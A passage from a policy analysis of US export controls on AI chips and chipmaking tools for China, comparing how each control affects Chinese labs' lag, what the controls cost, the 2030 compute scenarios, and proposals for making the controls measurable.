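If both factors matter and reinforce each other, Moonshot's delays should be longer than those at ByteDance and a lab like DeepSeek added together. But with only one lab of each kind, a single resignation or failed training run could produce the same result.

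Even a year without visible delays wouldn't show that the rule had failed. According to Kok and colleagues, before the rule IFP expected Chinese companies' access to compute in data centres abroad to grow from about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. If rentals stayed at a million, a before-and-after comparison would show no change, even though Chinese labs would have 1.8 million fewer H100 equivalents than IFP had projected.

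Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in compute in 2027, from six to one to 12 to one. Its scenario combines the limits on remote access with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences. If all three happen and Chinese models then fall further behind, the release dates will again fit several explanations. The causes would be easier to tell apart if Washington enforced the measures at different times, or if it licensed some data centres, refused similar ones and published its decisions.

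## What does the answer mean for which controls to keep?

American officials have to decide which controls to keep before anyone can tell from the models of 2027 which controls worked. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Congress is likely to pass three more measures by the end of 2026. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would write into law, for at least 18 months, the restrictions on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B300). Another, the MATCH Act, would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, the best chip-printing tools China can still get.

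To decide which controls to keep, officials need to know how much the lag would change if they dropped one control and kept the others, rather than that control's share of the past lag. In the invented example with two levers, distillation barriers added only one month on their own, but dropping them while keeping the chip controls would cut the lag by five months.

Something similar happens with real estimates of compute. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) assumed that American chipmakers would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, that three-quarters would go to American companies, and that China would make 167,000 of its own. If smugglers also got China 4% of American output, or about 276,000, the American advantage in that year's chips would fall by more than 60%:

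$$\frac{5.17}{0.167} \approx 31 \qquad\qquad \frac{5.17}{0.167 + 0.276} \approx 11.7$$

Enforcement has no effect without a ban, but neglecting it while a ban is in place would lose most of the advantage. The ban's value also depends on enforcement. If Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a half-size Blackwell, in proportion to its Chinese sales before 2022, the advantage would be 4 to 1. Dropping the ban would therefore cut the advantage almost eightfold if the ban had been well enforced, but less than threefold if it had been poorly enforced.

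### A removal that Beijing blocked

Washington partly lifted the chip ban in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales. Tang and Tran describe this as trading strict exclusion for managed access. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculated that sales up to the official cap would raise China's total processing power more than 250% above its projected 2026 level. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), the Institute for Progress expected unlimited sales to cut the American advantage in chips made in 2026 from between 21:1 and 49:1 to between 1.2:1 and 6.7:1.

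Beijing then held back some 600,000 H200s, so the actual effect has been far smaller. CFR had called Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Holding back the H200s counts against that reading, unless Beijing was waiting for Blackwells.

The effect of lifting the chip ban thus depends partly on a decision by the Chinese government. That decision can change, so even if the effect is small in 2026, it may not be in 2027.

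### What the controls cost

The most familiar cost of the controls is lost sales. Before them, Nvidia got 20% to 25% of its revenue from China, according to CFR, and that revenue helps pay for research on the next chips. For now, the loss is smaller than that share suggests, because Nvidia can barely meet American demand and can sell elsewhere what it can't sell in China. The Institute for Progress adds that the H200 and the Blackwells need much of the same scarce memory and packaging capacity, so in a shortage each H200 for China could mean fewer Blackwells for American buyers. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand.

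It is harder to estimate how much the controls have sped up Chinese self-reliance. In early 2025, overall investment in China's chip industry dipped slightly, but spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53%, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. Kyle Chan, in the testimony that Brookings published, says that SMIC has begun testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine and that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the more advanced extreme-ultraviolet kind. He thinks American controls pushed China's chip programme "into high gear". Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. Both can be right, because the controls could have sped up programmes that already existed. The study of the 2007 export rule found that Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patents.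 This is evidence for Chan's view, though getting a patent is much easier than building a working lithography machine.

Enforcement has been expensive and incomplete. According to McGuire, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington banned chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. Megaspeed had no customers and hardly any money, but because it was nominally Singaporean, suppliers could ship it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that technology for checking a chip's location could make smuggling negligible if Washington were willing to require it.

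China can also retaliate. Leland Miller, who serves on a congressional commission on China, told the same site that Beijing wants to use supply chains as leverage. But Beijing reacts to American policy as a whole, so nobody can say which control provoked a given response. This makes the harm done by each control hard to isolate, as its benefits are.

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* quotes critics who object that broad restrictions break up international research networks without measurably improving security. This objection applies more to the Entity List than to chip limits. Patenting by listed firms fell only where they had worked with Americans before, and their American partners presumably lost something too.

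Here is how the levers compare, using the earlier estimates of their effects:

| Lever | Likely effect of dropping only this one | Main costs of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the best chips | Large rise in Chinese compute, if Beijing allows imports and buyers have the money | Lost sales, smuggling, more demand for Huawei's chips |
| Limits on chipmaking tools | Small at first, then more and better Chinese chips | Lost sales for toolmakers, a protected market for their Chinese rivals |
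| Remote access rule | Chinese labs keep the third of their compute that is abroad | Lost business for data centres, legal uncertainty |
| Limits on investment | Probably small | Lost returns for American investors |
| Barriers to distillation | Perhaps four to five months off the lag, if the barriers had worked fully | Checks on honest customers, who also see less of a model's reasoning |

The November rule has created new legal uncertainty. It asserts that some earlier data centre deals with Chinese customers already needed licences, and the law firm Morrison Foerster considers such claims contestable.

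The table covers only the lag. A government might keep a control that doesn't slow Chinese labs, for example to keep chips from the Chinese military. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argues that nobody can reliably control who uses an H200 once it is in China.

### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group published scenarios on 2 December 2026 that come close to testing the removal of a whole package of controls. They compare the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies.

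In one, Washington takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and then falls. In the other, strict enforcement against remote access, smuggling and H200 sales doubles the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. The outcome in 2030 depends on how fast China's own chip production grows:

| Ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
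|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional approach | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Each column shows the effect of the policy if Chinese production would grow at the same pace either way. But opponents of strict controls say that controls make it grow faster. If they are completely right, we should compare strict enforcement with fast growth to the transactional approach with slow growth, and both give 5 to 1. Strict enforcement would then increase the advantage for a few years, but the gain would be gone by 2030.

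Within these figures, self-reliance can at most reduce the case for strict enforcement to a tie in 2030. A tie would still be a bad result for a policy with large costs, and a Chinese industry that had grown quickly until 2030 might keep growing quickly afterwards.

The years between also matter, but people disagree about how much. Rhodium Group traces the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the leader could soon gain a lasting advantage from it, which makes the ratio in 2027 crucial. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others treat it as a normal step in AI development, which makes 2030 and later years at least as important.

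These figures are all forecasts of compute, not capability. Under the rule for training runs of different sizes, the difference between ratios of 17 to 1 and 5 to 1 corresponds to about five to six months of lag, and the difference between 5 to 1 and 3 to 1 corresponds to about two months. This assumes that both countries know the same methods. The scenarios also leave out distillation, so a policy could produce the forecast compute ratio but change the lag by much less than these estimates.

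### Chips and remote access first

The Institute for Progress, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) and Anthropic would all start by limiting China's access to American chips. CFR says China equals or surpasses the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and is behind only in computing hardware. If so, selling chips to China would remove the only constraint holding its labs back. CFR calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Anthropic adds that a large lead would give American labs more time for safety testing and make talks with China on AI safety more productive.

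This position needs two causal claims: that extra chips would reach Chinese labs, and that the labs would turn them into better models. Beijing has so far been an obstacle to the former. Money could be another. CFR's illustration divides the H200s equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. At $25,000 each, the price of an H100, every company would need

$$750{,}000 \times \$25{,}000 \approx \$19\ \text{billion}$$

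for the chips alone. Alibaba's whole AI budget is about $18 billion a year. The companies would surely spend more if they could get the chips, but three million still looks more like an upper limit than a forecast. Anthropic itself writes that Chinese labs lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute, which fits poorly with its claim that "compute constraints" are what limits them.

The other claim has better support, since several Chinese lab leaders say they lack compute for research. But Liang also blamed annotation, and Yao blamed a reluctance to take risks. More chips would help with these two problems slowly, if at all.

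Priorities differ within this camp. The Institute for Progress thinks that blocking chip sales does the most to preserve the American advantage in the short term, and tighter limits on chipmaking tools do the most in the long term. Sanders puts the limits on tools first. The two controls are hard to rank because they reinforce each other.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive told a Senate committee in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the US is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, so his principles are compatible with limits on what China can buy.

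The argument for selling is that it would keep Chinese labs used to Nvidia's software as well as its hardware. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese chips had nearly 41%, according to figures that Brookings cites. A lab that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite its software and report faults, which makes the chips better for the next lab. If Nvidia's chips were freely available, few labs would switch. Huawei would have less revenue and fewer experienced users, and Washington could still threaten Beijing with cutting off supply in a crisis.

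All this depends on Nvidia's sales replacing Chinese chips instead of adding to them. The Institute for Progress says Nvidia's sales would add to Chinese chips, because Huawei can't make enough to satisfy Chinese demand and would sell all of its output anyway. The change in market share doesn't settle the matter, because blocking Nvidia's sales would raise Huawei's share even if Huawei's output stayed the same.

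However, this reply holds only while the tool controls remain in place. If Chinese factories could expand freely, Nvidia's sales might well take orders from Huawei and discourage investment. Selling chips while relaxing the tool controls would therefore be a different policy from selling chips while keeping those controls, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

It is also hard to keep a country dependent against its will. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might stop the sales, and that risk is partly why Beijing favours Huawei. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely isn't realistic. He sees the controls as a way to gain time. Huang, whose company would profit from the sales, would have a stronger case if Beijing had welcomed the H200.

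### Investing at home

Chan would keep the main export controls but put most of the government's effort elsewhere. In his testimony for Brookings, he names three gaps in the US: electricity for data centres, freely downloadable models, and compute for university research. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. American data centres will need about 9% of the country's electricity by 2030, and the industry warns of a bottleneck. Lagging by a few months on difficult tests doesn't stop China from putting AI into factories, hospitals and robots, which Chan considers Beijing's priority.

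Unlike the other positions, this one doesn't depend on a precise estimate of what the controls have done. It relies on the claims that controls slow China only for a while, that they speed up the development of its chip industry, and that the US would gain more from its own investment. The last claim is plausible for investment in electricity, since chips can't train models without power.

Those who put chips first can accept almost all of Chan's programme. Building power stations doesn't require selling chips to China, and refusing to sell chips costs the federal government little. The two policies compete mainly for the attention of officials and Congress. Anthropic also disputes Chan's emphasis, because it expects the most capable models to bring military and economic advantages that wide use of weaker ones can't match. If Anthropic is right, a lag of a few months could matter a great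 deal when, for example, a new model can find software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

### Keeping everything as insurance

Some of these disputes might seem unnecessary. If nobody knows which control works, why not keep them all?

There are good reasons to be cautious about lifting controls. Washington can't take back chips that Nvidia has delivered. Controls can also back each other up, so that each looks useless while the other is working. In the earlier case of overlapping levers, distillation barriers add nothing while the chip controls work, but if the chip controls collapsed, the barriers would keep the lag at 5 months instead of 4.

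But the barriers also have a cost. If there were a 20% chance of such a collapse, they would add an average of 0.2 months to the lag, which may or may not justify that cost. In the other example, where the levers reinforce each other, dropping the barriers takes 5 months off the lag. An official who doesn't know which example is closer to reality can't tell whether the barriers are worth keeping as insurance.

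One can even estimate what it would be worth to find out. Say that the official thinks both examples equally likely, ignores the chance of a collapse, and considers the costs of the barriers as bad as losing two months of lead. Keeping them has an expected net benefit of

$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 0 - 2 = 0.5 \text{ months}$$

so the official should keep them. With reliable attribution, the official would keep them only if the levers reinforce each other, for an expected benefit of $0.5 \times (5 - 2) = 1.5$ months. Knowing the answer is worth a month of lead. The numbers are invented, but the gain is real whenever the answer could change the decision.

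Keeping several controls as insurance also works badly if they can all fail together. Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies and is suspected of smuggling others into China, so the same weak company checks may have undermined two controls at once. Keeping a control can also have irreversible effects. If it leads Chinese engineers to master a chipmaking tool, they will still have that skill after the control is dropped.

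The argument for keeping every control is a better case for keeping existing ones for a year or two than for adding new ones. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, strongly support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests. The argument for keeping everything does not help Congress tell the two kinds apart.

### Controls that researchers could evaluate

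Washington could learn the most from its controls by starting them at different times for similar companies, but this change would also have the greatest drawbacks. If BIS had randomly given half of the foreign data centres with Chinese tenants six extra months before the remote access rule applied, researchers could have compared the Chinese labs that rented from each half. But the Institute for Progress had expected Chinese access to foreign compute to grow by 1.8 million H100 equivalents in 2027. If that growth were steady and split evenly between the two halves, the delay would have allowed 450,000 of them, which is a lot of compute to allow for an experiment. Tenants would also have moved from the restricted half to the other, which would have weakened the rule and spoiled the comparison.

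Staggering controls does less harm where Washington can undo the effects of a delay. Rental contracts can end, so restricting rentals late would give Chinese users some extra months of use. But a lithography machine goes on printing chips for years, and Chinese factories would buy as many as they could before a deadline. So Congress should be least willing to delay the MATCH Act's tool ban for the sake of evaluation.

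Officials would give up even less by holding a lottery among borderline licence applications. They could approve the clearly harmless applications, refuse the clearly dangerous ones and draw lots among the rest, about which they were nearly indifferent anyway. But there may be only a few dozen such cases, too few to detect anything but a large effect on the labs involved.

Publishing predictions would make the controls almost no less effective. When BIS announced the remote access rule, it didn't say how much computing was involved, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. Without a figure, nobody can say later whether the rule did what officials expected. Forecasts in the press are no better. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, relays a report by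 the American broadcaster CNBC that chip limits and efforts against distillation could widen the gap through 2027. The forecast doesn't say by how many months and combines the effects of both measures, so it would be hard to prove wrong.

A useful prediction would name a measure, a date and a number for each lever. The measure needs to be fixed in advance because the expected effects are small. If the compute ratio doubled from 6:1 to 12:1, as in Rhodium Group's strict scenario, the rule for training runs implies about three more months of lag. Kimi K3's lag on its release day was between 2.8 and 5.3 months, depending on the counting rule, so anyone free to choose the rule afterwards could make most of the effect appear or disappear. If officials worry that detailed forecasts would reveal what they know about Chinese data centres, they could publish only totals, or leave the details with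 congressional auditors until the date has passed.

Better reporting by cloud providers is the one change that could also make the controls stronger. McGuire says investigators still need to find out how many chips went to which data centres in Southeast Asia. The November rule requires some exporters to file reports, but these show only who received the chips, not who uses them. Providers could report each quarter how much compute they rent to customers from each country, with each customer assigned to the country where its ultimate parent company is located. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could still add such a requirement.

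Reports would miss customers like Megaspeed that pass for Singaporean. Providers would also have a reason to overlook suspicious customers if BIS used the reports to punish providers. They would report more honestly if BIS promised to use the data only for statistics, but BIS would then give up some of its best evidence against violators. Some customers would move to providers outside American reach. Rhodium Group's transactional approach would produce the most complete records, because Chinese companies would rent openly from a few large American firms. Under strict enforcement, the remaining rentals would go mostly to companies that report nothing.
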